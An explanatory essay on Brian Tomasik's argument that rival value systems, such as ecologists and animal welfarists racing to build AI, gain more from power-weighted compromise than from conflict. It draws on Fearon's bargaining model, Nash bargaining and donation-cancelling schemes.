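# Brian Tomasik's case for compromise among value systems

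## Before 2013: why rivals fight when a deal would serve both

Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that groups with different values who compete for power can usually each expect more from a deal than from fighting until one of them takes everything. Tomasik writes about how to reduce suffering, and wrote the essay partly for other "suffering reducers", people who put that aim first. The essay dates from 26 July 2013, was last updated on 18 February 2018, and is hosted on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Its main example is a race between two ideologies to build the first artificial general intelligence, after which the winner could shape the future as it liked. Political scientists had already worked through why states go to war when a deal would serve both sides.

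Three ideas recur in the argument. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a side with a 50% chance of a prize it values at 100, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 50. The disagreement point is what each side can expect if they reach no deal. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one side better off and no side worse off, each judging by its own values. Rivals have a reason to settle when some deal is a Pareto improvement on the disagreement point. This raises the questions of how often such deals exist and why, if they do exist, people so often miss them.

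### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon began from the fact that war is wasteful. Whatever the result, both sides would have done better to accept it without fighting. They know this before they start, so Fearon asked what stops them from agreeing then.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 to whoever holds all of it. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and A loses a and B loses b from the fighting itself, whoever wins. A's expected value from war is then p − a, and B's is 1 − p − b. Now suppose they split the prize instead, with x going to A and 1 − x to B. A prefers the split to war if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, that is, if x is less than p + b. Every split that gives A between p − a and p + b is better for both than fighting. Such splits exist as long as the fighting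 itself causes some loss.

If A has a p = 0.5 chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, and both do better with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If A is stronger, with p = 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9. B then gets between 0.1 and 0.3, which is still more than the 0.1 it could expect from fighting.

Fearon's proof assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, that the sides can divide the prize finely, and that neither side likes gambling with the stakes. Each is either risk-neutral, caring only about the average result, or risk-averse, preferring a sure half to a coin flip for the whole. Risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, and Fearon points out that two risk-averse sides would have such deals even if war cost them nothing.

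Tomasik cites this result to support dividing things roughly according to each side's chance of winning, which goes slightly beyond what Fearon showed. A split at exactly p always lies inside the range, but nothing in the model favors it over other splits in the range, and the two sides will disagree about which one they want.

### Why rivals miss the deal

Fearon's second task was to explain why rational leaders fight anyway, and he found three candidate answers.

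One is private information combined with a motive to bluff. Fearon imagines two people who can split $100 if they agree on how, or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. At even odds the fight is worth $30 to each, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. But if each is sure of winning, the fight looks worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80. Two rational sides with the same information ought to arrive at the same odds, so a disagreement like this has to come from something that one side knows and the other doesn't, such as the state of its army or its public's patience for a long war. The obvious remedy is to tell each other. The trouble is that a side that looks stronger gets better terms, so each has a reason to exaggerate and neither has much reason to believe what it hears. (Leaders can also misjudge their chances through nationalism, or because wars are complicated.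 Fearon thinks this entirely plausible but doesn't count it as a fully rational explanation.)

Commitment problems can also lead to fighting, when a deal that would serve both sides fails because one cannot trust the other to keep it. Suppose a declining state has a rising neighbour. The neighbour would gladly promise good treatment in future in return for not being attacked now, but once it is strong it will have every reason to break the promise, and no higher authority will stop it. The declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. Robert Powell (2006) later linked several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power, including disputes over things that themselves confer power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Tomasik grants that deals are much harder to keep in AI development, where one faction might end up with no opposition left.

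The last possible explanation is that the sides cannot divide the prize. The Franco-Prussian war, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be split. Fearon found this the least convincing of the three explanations. States can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell went further and argued that some deals are better than war for both sides even when the prize is indivisible. A lottery that matches each side's odds of winning the war gives both the same chance at the throne without the losses of fighting. The remaining obstacle is that the loser might not respect the draw, which is again a commitment problem.

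Tomasik also considers why animals fight when they could compromise. Two evenly matched bull seals could split a harem of 100 cows equally and avoid injury. Perhaps seals never evolved to do this because judging the odds is harder than fighting. But animals may settle more often than we think, since a display of size can scare off a rival, and the fights we notice are the cases where that failed. Likewise, we can learn little from a list of wars about how many human disputes ended in a bargain.

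### Hanson and Caplan

In 2009 two economists argued over a more general form of the same claim. In *Prefer Peace*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson complained that people who oppose ordinary war still admire uncompromising conflict nearly everywhere else. An earlier post had proposed a compromise between the ideals people profess and the goals their choices serve, and most commenters had preferred to pick a side. Hanson answered that "every side can expect to get more of what it wants" from compromise than from all-out conflict.

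Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan (2009) called this wishful thinking in a reply on EconLog. He wrote that some people surely have a comparative advantage in conflict, and that one willing combatant is enough to start a conflict.

The first objection is fairly easy to answer with Fearon's model. Being good at fighting raises p, which moves the range of acceptable deals in the fighter's favour without eliminating it. The second is harder, because the other side can buy off a combatant who wants the prize, but perhaps not one who enjoys fighting for its own sake (an exception Fearon allows for) or one whose promise to stop is worthless. Caplan's readers soon ran into this problem. One asked what a compromise between settlers and Native Americans could have looked like, given how much the settlers went on to win. Another replied that Native Americans would have done better to give up most of their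 land if they had a guarantee of keeping the rest, though in fact they could not get such a guarantee.

Hanson then added a response to the original post, conceding that parties cannot always enforce deals, that showing interest in a deal may send the wrong signal, and that getting the best terms may require threatening a fight. Even so, he wrote, "there is some deal that beats each conflict for each party." This is a weaker claim than the one Caplan attacked, because it is only that a better deal exists, which is Fearon's result, and leaves open whether anyone should expect to get it.

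### Cancelling opposed donations

Charities offer a clearer test because neither side has to disarm. Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord. Charities for and against gun control, or for and against abortion, spend much of their money undoing each other's work. They could agree to cancel part of this spending and give the money to a cause both support, such as aid to poor countries, without changing the balance between them.

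Ord later worked this out in detail in *Moral Trade* (2015), as one case of an exchange that each party thinks makes the world better by its own moral view. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. They agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still redirect $1,000 each, and he would give the other $9,000 to gun control as planned. The deal can also work when they disagree about some of the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then see the two original donations as equivalent to a net $500 for their own side. Both should still prefer to send $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

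In 2013 Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that did this, and he offered five guesses as to why. Perhaps society hadn't got round to it. Perhaps each side overrates what its own dollars achieve, or feels obliged to pretend they achieve more than they do. One side may in fact be more effective per dollar, in which case a fair exchange would not be one for one, and the weaker side would have to admit that. The charities may not be true opposites, because Planned Parenthood provides many services besides lobbying. And political donors may care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy, a suggestion Tomasik takes from a commenter on the forum LessWrong. The guesses about effectiveness resemble Fearon's private information. The last guess is more damaging, because a donor who gives to show loyalty gains nothing from a cancelled donation.

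Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge had already tried to match donations intended for the two main parties against each other and send the matched money to charity. Its founder, Eric Zolt, asked the Federal Election Commission for legal advice, the commission split 3–3, and according to Ord the site came down before any trade took place. The FEC's *AO 2015-08* (2015), an advisory opinion, later allowed the scheme and gave an example. If members pledge $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to the opponent, $1,400 goes to charity, the first candidate gets $300 and the second gets nothing, which leaves the same $300 gap as if the members had donated to the candidates directly.

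Repledge had permission to operate but never got past testing, according to Eric Neyman's *Getting money out of politics and into charity*, a 2020 appeal for help with a new version. Its founders blamed the law more than the technology, and warned that the parties would very likely sue despite the ruling. Zolt guessed that a similar platform would cost about $250,000. Neyman's team called theirs Pact, consulted several lawyers and a few campaign consultants, and then wrote to past campaign donors. In April 2021, Neyman reported in *Status update* that about 2,000 emails had brought five survey replies, all from Democrats. Three were interested, but only one both wanted to use the platform and agreed to hear from the team when it opened. The team estimated that a mailing of that size needed five such people to pay for itself.

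Pact did not last. Its founder later explained, in a comment on the 2025 LessWrong post *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*, that making it happen was no one's first priority. The post was about another attempt, the Double Impact Project, which pools pledges to each party and cancels the matching amounts. It had not taken off either. DuelGood, a nonprofit, does much the same for opposed causes and sends the money to a fund run by the charity evaluator GiveWell, as its founders describe in *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations*.

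This evidence doesn't help much in deciding which of Tomasik's guesses is right. Five survey replies are too few, and the list did not include legal risk or a shortage of committed people, the obstacles that stopped the early attempts. But the discussions around these projects did bring out two problems that more money and better lawyers would not fix.

The first problem is that someone who would have given $100 to charity anyway can pledge it to a party, wait for a match, and so take $100 from the opposing campaign. The sincere donor on the other side gives up a campaign donation and gets nothing in return. Ord had called the general problem counterfactual trust: each party needs to know what the other would have done without the deal, which a receipt cannot show. Neyman considered sending only half of the matched money to charity, which removes most of the incentive to cheat but also gives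 up half of the benefit.

The other problem is that two donors cannot bind everyone else on their sides. A commenter on the 2025 post imagined both parties' supporters cancelling $1 billion each, after which one donor gives $1 million directly to a campaign, making it the only money in the race. The more successful the scheme becomes, the more tempting it is to stay out of it, at least for donors who care mainly about winning. This is the kind of commitment problem Fearon described. It hardly matters at the scale attempted so far, but it would matter a good deal if cancelling became common.

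### What Tomasik took and what he added

A conversation with Lucius Caviola prompted the 2013 essay. Tomasik also credits writings by Jonah Sinick and Paul Christiano, and an email from Pablo Stafforini that led to a section on disagreements about facts. He owes most to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and the long-run future, and says the essay "draws heavily" from Shulman's ideas. He specifically credits Shulman with the point that risk aversion encourages cooperation, which Fearon had already made about states.

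The essay adds a different source of gain to Fearon's account. In Fearon's basic model, A and B want more of the same thing, so one's gain is the other's loss, and peace can only save them the costs and risks of a fight. Tomasik's rivals want different things from the same world. Ecologists who want to preserve wild nature and animal welfarists who want to end the suffering in it can look for arrangements that keep what the ecologists prize most and remove the suffering whose loss would matter least to them. Both may then do better than the average of winning and losing, even if fighting would have had no costs. Fearon noticed that most disputes have several dimensions and that states can link issues, but he used this to explain why so few prizes are really indivisible.

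The gain from compromise depends on what the two sides value. In a footnote, Tomasik considers two risk-neutral factions, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. The paperclip faction has twice the power of the other, and it is indifferent between a guaranteed two-thirds of all resources and a two-thirds chance of getting everything. If fighting uses up no resources, neither side strictly gains from a deal.

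## July 2013: Tomasik's argument and its mathematics

Tomasik's main example has two ideologies whose aims conflict less completely than those of the paperclip and staple factions. The deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while the animal welfarists would accept losing most wild habitat to reduce that suffering. Tomasik gives each side a 50% chance of winning the race to build the first general AI.

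### Ecologists and welfarists

Tomasik scores total victory as 100 for the winner and 0 for the loser, so each side expects 50 from the race. But the ecologists may care more about the diversity of species than the number of animals, and more about big, majestic animals than termites and cockroaches. Some might accept lifelike robots that lose consciousness when a predator eats them, or a virtual wilderness without the suffering. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with insects that the big animals don't depend on, and to keep some of every species. If the ecologists find this about 60% as good as total victory, both sides get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

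The 60 is an assumption that depends on how readily ecologists accept substitutes. Tomasik admits that some won't accept them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, has written that he is glad to know there are predators in his woods, and that "robot beasties" would satisfy him less.

Let W be the value the welfarists get and E the value the ecologists get. If the welfarists win a fight with probability p, then W is 100p and E is 100(1 − p). As p varies, these points form a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 0). A deal can beat fighting for both sides only if some achievable outcome lies above that line, which means the frontier, the curve of best achievable outcomes, has to bulge outward.

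For illustration, Tomasik uses the frontier E = 100 − W²/100. When W rises from 0 to 10, the ecologists lose only 1 point, because they care little about the first animals removed. When it rises from 90 to 100, they lose 19. At W = 60 they still have 64, slightly more than in the story.

The curve bulges because the two sides rank the animals differently. Insects may account for much of the suffering but very little of what ecologists love about nature. If every 1% of suffering removed also took away 1% of what the ecologists value, the frontier would be straight and a deal would offer no more than the average of winning and losing. Tomasik writes that we should expect a bulge whenever two sets of values are not "complete polar opposites", but his footnote about paperclips and staples gives a counterexample. Neither faction objects to the other's product, yet the frontier is straight because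 both want the same steel.

### Where the gains come from

Compromise can benefit both sides even if neither is risk-averse, because they may want different resources. Tomasik imagines a race between paperclip maximisers and "eudaimons", who want to fill the universe with flourishing simulated minds. If both are risk-neutral, a chance p of winning everything is worth the same to them as owning a fraction p of everything, so we can treat the race as if each side already owned its share and could trade. The paperclippers need planets with iron and carbon for steel, and the eudaimons need stars for energy. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning and places 80% of its total value on the resource it prefers and 20% on the other. Owning half of everything is then worth 50 to each. If the paperclippers take all the planets and the eudaimons take all the stars, each gets 80.

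One side may also be able to serve the other using few extra resources. Tomasik returns to the paperclip faction with twice the power of its rival, and adds a staple design with room for paperclips inside. The staple faction would not normally bother to use this design, but could offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources. Suppose each unit of resources spent on staples can also produce a quarter of a unit's worth of paperclips without using any more resources. If the staple faction gets 40% of the resources, the paperclip faction gets 60% plus the equivalent of another 10% in enclosed paperclips. Both do better than they could expect from fighting, which would give the paperclip faction two-thirds and the staple faction one-third.

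In the case closest to Tomasik's own concerns, one side gives another resources in return for not causing suffering. Many factions might want to run learning programs that contain "suffering subroutines", parts that suffer as a by-product of the computation. Tomasik compares these to pollution, and suggests a bargain of the kind the economist Ronald Coase described between polluters and the people they harm. Suffering reducers would give up some of the stars and planets they might have won, and the others would use slightly less efficient programs that don't suffer. Suppose the suffering reducers have a 10% chance of winning and the painless programs are 2% less efficient. If the suffering reducers accept 5% of the resources, the others get 95% × 0.98, or about 93% of what total victory with the original programs would bring. That is more than the 90% they could expect without the bargain,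 and the suffering reducers prevent the suffering for certain instead of with a 10% chance.

A smaller compromise could happen well before anyone controls the universe. In another of Tomasik's examples, a robotics company trains its robots with an effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners want a ban. The legislature compromises by allowing the algorithm only when the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. This ends most of the suffering while letting the company keep the uses it values most.

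### Half for certain, or an even chance of everything

The remaining source of gain is risk aversion. Whether a side prefers half of all resources to a coin flip for the whole depends on how value grows with resources. Counting the whole as 1, the comparison looks like this:

| Value of a share s | Half for certain | 50% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of s | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| s (linear) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
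| s squared | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Someone who values resources by their square root gains about 41% by settling, even if fighting would use up no resources. An extreme case is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and would gain little from a second galaxy. Her expected value is roughly the probability that a deal goes through, which could be vastly higher than her chance of winning the universe. Tomasik suggests such people might bargain together, much as employees buy group insurance.

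Insurance also shows that both sides can gain from a deal when only one is risk-averse. An insurer barely minds the risk of a single claim, but the customer minds it a lot, so both gain from the policy. Likewise, suppose a faction with linear values and one with square-root values have even odds of winning a fight for all the resources. The square-root faction would accept anything over a quarter of the resources, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.5, its expected value from fighting. The linear faction would accept anything over half. Any deal that gives the risk-averse side between 25% and 50% leaves both better off.

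How much they gain depends heavily on the exact curve. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studied a related problem, in which agents too far apart to interact may still serve each other's values because they reason alike. If value grows with the square root of resources, an agent that thinks half of the others share its values gains 41% by cooperating rather than acting alone. If it thinks three-quarters do, it gains 5%. With logarithmic values, which flatten out faster, and a billion units of resources, the gains are about 93% and 30%. So knowing only that returns diminish isn't enough to judge whether a compromise is worth much trouble.

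Tomasik accepts that some agents would prefer not to compromise. An agent might believe, for instance, that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would then make a brain only a quarter as valuable as the largest possible one, so the agent would rather risk getting nothing for a chance at all of it. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Fearon similarly doubted that many state leaders had liked gambling on war, with Hitler a possible exception.

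Even these agents have more room for a deal than the essay allows. Given a 50% chance of winning everything in a fight, an agent with quadratic values would instead accept a guaranteed 71% or so of the resources, since 0.71 squared is roughly 0.5. A rival with square-root values and the same odds would accept 25%. These shares total 96%, so a deal can leave both slightly better off than fighting.

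If both sides have quadratic values, no division of the resources will satisfy them, but a lottery like the one for the Spanish throne could. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, extends that argument to states that like risk. If fighting would destroy a tenth of the resources, each side's expected value from the fight is 0.5 × 0.9², or about 0.41, compared with 0.5 from the lottery and 0.25 from an equal split. The lottery is better for both if they can trust the loser to accept the result.

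### Dividing the gains

When the frontier bulges outward, many deals are better for both sides than fighting, and the sides still have to choose one. In an appendix, Tomasik changes the odds so that the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning and the ecologists 80%. The disagreement point is now (20, 80). On the same curve, the welfarists could get anything from 20 to about 44.7 without pushing the ecologists below 80.

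Self-interest alone does not determine which point in this range the two sides agree on. If the ecologists firmly demand 90, for example, the welfarists do best to accept what that leaves them, because demanding more would wreck the deal. The same is true of any other demand in the range.

Tomasik uses the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is

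(W − 20)(E − 80) = (W − 20)(20 − W²/100).

Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives 3W² − 40W − 2000 = 0, and the positive solution is W = 100/3. The welfarists get about 33.3 and the ecologists about 88.9. The essay's table includes only even values of W, apart from the endpoint, and the largest product in it is at W = 34, so Tomasik gives the answer as about (34, 88).

John Nash's reason for multiplying the gains was that no other rule satisfies four conditions at once, which *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out briefly. The rule must leave no mutual gain unused, and it must treat the sides alike if their positions are alike. The deal must also stay the same if one side's scores are rescaled, or if options that nobody would have chosen are removed. The condition about rescaling matters here because the ecologists' and welfarists' scores have no common unit. The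 welfarists' gain of 13.3 and the ecologists' gain of 8.9 therefore don't show that the welfarists got the better deal.

The last condition is the most disputed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drops it and gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. In this example, the welfarists could gain at most 24.7 and the ecologists at most 16, and the rule gives about (33.5, 88.8). The choice between the two rules hardly matters in this case.

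The essay also considers a simpler method, which is to write each value system as a list of weights, multiply each list by that system's power and add the lists together. If paperclips have twice the power of staples, the total is (2, 1), which Tomasik reads as two-thirds of the resources for paperclips and one-third for staples. But if the sides tried to maximise that sum, they would make only paperclips, because each unit of resources spent on paperclips counts double. A different proposal for adding up values, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong made in the LessWrong post *Gains from trade: Slug versus Galaxy*, had the same problem. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment, and Armstrong agreed, that if Alice and Carol both have linear values and Alice starts with slightly more, Armstrong's rule gives Alice everything.

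With three or more factions, a deal can also fail because some of them leave to make their own. Suppose any two of three factions could together take the whole prize. If all three agree on equal thirds, two of them can leave and take half each. The excluded faction can then offer one of those two 60% to switch. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by leaving. Tomasik cites three proposals for dividing the gains among several factions, which rest on different axioms and may give different answers. More recently, Ray and Vohra (2024) kept Nash's product of gains but limited the acceptable deals according to what each subgroup could get alone. A rule like this can select a deal only if some division satisfies every subgroup.

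### Does power have to decide the terms?

Tomasik claims that compromises "are necessarily weighted by power". The terms depend on each side's chance of winning if it keeps fighting, which in turn depends on its money, technology, political support and prospects for growth. He compares this to valuing a startup. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012, but a young company can also sell too early. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering may grow a lot, so he wouldn't settle now for small concessions.

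Tomasik acknowledges that this conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. The political philosopher John Rawls denied that dividing things by "threat advantage" was a conception of justice at all. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes him as writing that fair conditions for agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time". Tomasik answers that power seems unavoidable. Each of us can give every organism equal weight in our own values, but the stronger side will not accept a deal that gives it less than it expects from fighting.

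Tomasik's claim doesn't really contradict Rawls, because Tomasik is predicting which agreements the parties will accept, while Rawls was asking which are just. His prediction is right about the limits of the bargain. An equal outcome on the essay's curve would give each side about 62, and ecologists who expect 80 from a fight would refuse it. But the odds only rule out deals that give the welfarists less than 20 or the ecologists less than 80. Ideas of fairness could still decide where the welfarists end up between 20 and 44.7.

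A harder problem is that the answer depends heavily on what would happen without a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, ran into this when they treated a person's conflicting moral theories as if they were bargaining. A party that stands to gain little from agreement is in a stronger position, so the choice of disagreement point shapes the result. One of their candidates, the "random dictator" point, gives each theory full control with a probability equal to the person's confidence in it. Tomasik's fight for total control has the same form. Another candidate starts each theory from its worst available outcome. For the essay's curve, the Nash solution varies as follows:

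| If there is no deal | Welfarists, ecologists without a deal | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| They fight at 20:80 odds | 20, 80 | 33, 89 |
| They fight, and it costs the ecologists 10 | 20, 70 | 39, 85 |
| Each gets its worst outcome | 0, 0 | 58, 67 |

The frontier is the same in every row, yet the welfarists' result ranges from 33 to 58. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also use a version of Nash's rule that gives more weight to the gains of theories the person has more confidence in. If the factions used their odds as weights and kept (20, 80) as the disagreement point, power would count twice and the welfarists would get only about 26.

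For a race to build AI, the odds of winning are a natural starting point, but a race could also end in a disaster that leaves both sides with almost nothing. That would move the disagreement point toward the last row and help the weaker side. In the middle row, the welfarists do better if they can make fighting worse for the ecologists, which gives them a reason to make threats. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, a reply to Rawls's objections, instead proposes that the parties choose their disagreement points by a moral rule and treat them as rights, so that they bargain from equal positions. But the stronger side would have to accept that rule first, and Tomasik would presumably ask why it should.

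Laboratory experiments suggest that people use their power less fully than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Analysis of Asymmetric Power in Conflict Bargaining* (2013), Sieberg, Clark and colleagues had people bargain in two stages, with a random contest if they failed to agree. Power was the chance of winning the contest, as in Tomasik's essay. Stronger players demanded more, but demands rose less steeply with power than predicted, and a significant share of pairs ended up in conflict even though the theory predicted none. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013), Anbarci and Feltovich found that people responded only about half as much as predicted when their own or their opponent's disagreement payoff changed. Anbarci also describes an experiment in which people earned these payoffs and one player could sometimes get more than half the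 total without a deal, but players still made too little use of their position. These experiments count against the word "necessarily", though they are weak evidence about rival AI developers because the stakes were small and the players may have felt that an even split was decent.

People also refuse some bargains however good the terms. Tomasik mentions research on sacred values, such as those at stake in disputes over holy places, abortion or Iran's nuclear programme, in which offering money made people less willing to compromise. A frontier cannot capture this, because it shows only how much each side gets, not what kind of payment the other side offers. An ecologist who considers wilderness sacred might accept fewer insects in exchange for permanent protection of the great forests, but refuse to trade the forests for a galaxy. Tomasik takes some hope from evidence that people will compromise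 on one sacred value in return for another.

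## From late 2013: compromise as a strategy for reducing suffering

Suffering reducers are a small group, and a small group that fights for total control of the future will probably get nothing. Since the expected value of fighting is close to zero, even a modest concession from a stronger group can be an improvement. Tomasik concluded that promoting compromise is among the most important projects suffering reducers can take on. He worked out how to do this in several companion essays, which the Center on Long-Term Risk also hosts. He wrote most of them between autumn 2013 and January 2014.

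### What to concede and what to ask for

Many people hope that humanity will settle other planets and eventually other galaxies. Tomasik has serious reservations, because a civilisation on that scale could contain vastly more suffering than Earth does, for instance in simulated wild animals or suffering subroutines. But he is willing to let others pursue colonisation because they care about it a lot, and he hopes that in return they will consider safeguards against future suffering. In *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), he says that suffering reducers should accept colonisation as long as colonisers work harder to reduce the suffering it brings, and that colonisers should put more effort into making it humane and well governed and less into making it more likely.

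It isn't obvious what the colonisers gain from this. By Tomasik's own account, the terms of a deal depend on power, and a small group that can do little to stop colonisation has little to offer by accepting it. The proposal is more plausible as a request for a small concession. If painless programs are only 2% less efficient, as in the earlier example, a coloniser who dislikes suffering even slightly might adopt them for almost nothing in return. Magnus Vinding (2020) similarly argues in *Why altruists should be cooperative* that most people would agree to prevent intense suffering if they had to give up very little to do so.

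Vinding's short essay restates Tomasik's case. In its illustration, two factions that might get far less by fighting could each achieve 80% of their aims by compromising. He adds reasons to cooperate that don't depend on a bargain. People are more willing to join a friendly movement than a hostile one, and a movement that needlessly provokes others may make its own values a target for revenge. Vinding thinks altruists often fail to cooperate because berating outsiders is a way to show commitment to the cause. But a wish to conform or avoid confrontation can make people too accommodating, and he sees good reasons not to cooperate with aggressive opponents.

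### Tolerance, institutions and persuasion

Tomasik's *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (2013) lists ways to make deals easier. One is to bring people with different moral views together. If the deep ecologists and animal welfarists talk until everyone cares equally about wild nature and animal suffering, they will choose roughly the policies that two equally strong sides would have bargained for. Nobody has to enforce a contract, because each person now wants the result. Tomasik admits that this is cruder than a carefully designed bargain, but it needs no new institutions. Both sides should welcome it only if the mixture reflects their relative power. Some groups have reason to refuse, such as a sect that expects its members to drift away once they mix with outsiders.

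Democracy lets people settle disputes with votes and money instead of violence, provided they trust each other to respect the result. Trade gives countries a reason to stay on good terms, though Tomasik mentions the historian Margaret MacMillan's doubts, and economic ties did not prevent the First World War. Openness between governments makes treaties easier to check. The physicist Leo Szilard pointed out that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince an enemy that the country isn't planning a surprise attack. Tomasik hopes for a world government that could eventually enforce bargains between countries. Short of that, countries can write clear rules, monitor each other and make sure they expect to keep dealing with each other. He doesn't expect to find many neglected opportunities, because so many people already work for peace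 and tolerance, but he considers the work a relatively safe bet.

Suffering reducers also try to change people's minds, and in the first essay Tomasik argues that whether this is another way of fighting depends on the method. If an activist persuades supporters of the death penalty with evidence, logic or a clear thought experiment, most of them should be glad, because they want their opinions to be well informed. If she uses deceptive images, ominous music or smears, she only moves power from one side to the other. Two opposed lobby groups that both use such methods would do better if they each cut some of their spending.

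However, the listener decides which methods are legitimate. Tomasik imagines a farmer, Joe, who believes in slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind, even by argument. Persuading Joe would technically harm him by his own values. But his side has so little chance of winning that a compromise weighted by power would still be more than 99% against slavery. His opponents could also offer him a couple of shirts in return for letting them persuade him.

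Even welcome persuasion complicates a deal, because it changes the balance of power that the next deal depends on. Ecologists who make a deal with the welfarists today would want to know whether the welfarists will keep recruiting and then ask for new terms.

### Emacs and Vi

Tomasik uses an example to show why helping a rival can benefit the helper. Two clubs, one promoting the text editor Emacs and the other Vi, have booths at the same university fair. Each can spend an hour helping to organise the fair, which brings each club 10 sign-ups, or working on its own booth, which brings it 15 and its rival none. Each club thinks the other's editor is harmful, so it subtracts half a point for every sign-up its rival gets.

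If both help with the fair, each club gets 20 sign-ups and values the result at 20 − 10 = 10. If both work on their own booths, each gets 15 and values the result at 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. If only Emacs helps, it gets 10 sign-ups and Vi gets 25, so the result is worth −2.5 to Emacs and 20 to Vi. The table gives Emacs's payoff first:

| | Vi helps | Vi works on its own booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs helps | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
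| Emacs works on its own booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Whatever Vi does, Emacs gains 10 by working on its own booth, and Vi faces the same choice. If the fair happens only once, both clubs will neglect the fair and get 7.5 each instead of the 10 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating but both do worse if neither cooperates.

But the fair may return next year. Suppose each club helps until the other fails to, and then never helps again. Let d be how much next year's fair counts compared with this year's. It may be less than 1 because the clubs are impatient, or because there might not be another fair. Helping every year is worth 10/(1 − d) in total. Cheating brings 20 this year and 7.5 in every later year, so helping is at least as good if

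10/(1 − d) ≥ 20 + 7.5d/(1 − d).

This simplifies to d ≥ 0.8, so the clubs can keep cooperating if next year counts at least 80% as much as this year. Tomasik doesn't calculate this threshold, but it follows from his numbers. A milder penalty gives the same threshold. If the wronged club withdraws for only one year, and the cheating club helps that year to make amends, cheating gains 10 now and loses 12.5 the year after.

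The arithmetic also supports Tomasik's advice to help when it takes little sacrifice. A club that helps loses 10 points and its rival gains 12.5, and the threshold is the ratio of the two, 0.8. If the helper lost only 1 point, cooperation would survive even if next year counted only 8% as much as this year. Hostility makes cooperation harder. If the clubs didn't mind each other's sign-ups, the threshold would fall to 0.5. If each club subtracted a full point for every rival sign-up, both would score zero whether they both helped or both worked on their own booths, so they would have no reason to cooperate.

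Tomasik's rule is to help other value systems when you can do a lot for them with little sacrifice, and to avoid harming them seriously for a small benefit. This applies more strongly to powerful value systems. If their supporters exploit you, he advises you to stop cooperating until they start again. He also advises against cheating in secret, because getting caught once could ruin your reputation.

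Tomasik admits that compromise can fail. The other side may cheat and get away with it, and cooperation is much harder to restore among many groups than between two. He thinks President Obama repeatedly made concessions to Republicans and got nothing in return. Small deals may not be worth negotiating and checking. It can also be hard to tell whether a government changed its policy as a concession or would have done so anyway, the same problem Ord raised about donors.

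### An estimate of 60,000 years

In *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014), Tomasik tries to put a number on the value of this work. He imagines two superpowers racing to build AI, one of which cares slightly more about suffering. If it wins, the future contains an amount of suffering X, and if the other wins, 1.02X. With even odds the expected amount is 1.01X. He supposes that a compromise would bring this down to 1.009X, a reduction of about 1 in 1,000. He then multiplies this by the chance that such a situation arises and that one person's work for a year affects it:

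| Assumption | Factor |
|---|---|
| Humanity avoids extinction from causes other than AI for a few centuries | 40% |
| Humanity develops strong AI in that time | 20% |
| The AI takes on human values | 5% |
| Those values last indefinitely | 5% |
| Nations would otherwise race to build it | 10% |
| A worldwide effort turns the race into a compromise | 10% |
| One year of work as a share of that effort | 1 in 10 billion |
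| Reduction in suffering from compromise | 1 in 1,000 |
| The difference between the superpowers' AIs would have been permanent | 10% |
| Chance that the work helps, minus chance that it harms | 65% − 35% = 0.3 |

The product is 6 × 10⁻²¹ of all future suffering. To estimate that total, Tomasik starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure of 10⁴⁸ years of experience in our supercluster of galaxies. He assumes that 1 in 100,000 of those years consists of suffering, and that a future on this scale has a 1 in 100 million chance. He then divides by another 10 billion, because it seems unlikely that people alive now could influence so much. This leaves 10²⁵ years of suffering, and a year of work prevents an expected 60,000 of them. If a year of work costs $150,000, each dollar prevents about 150 days of suffering.

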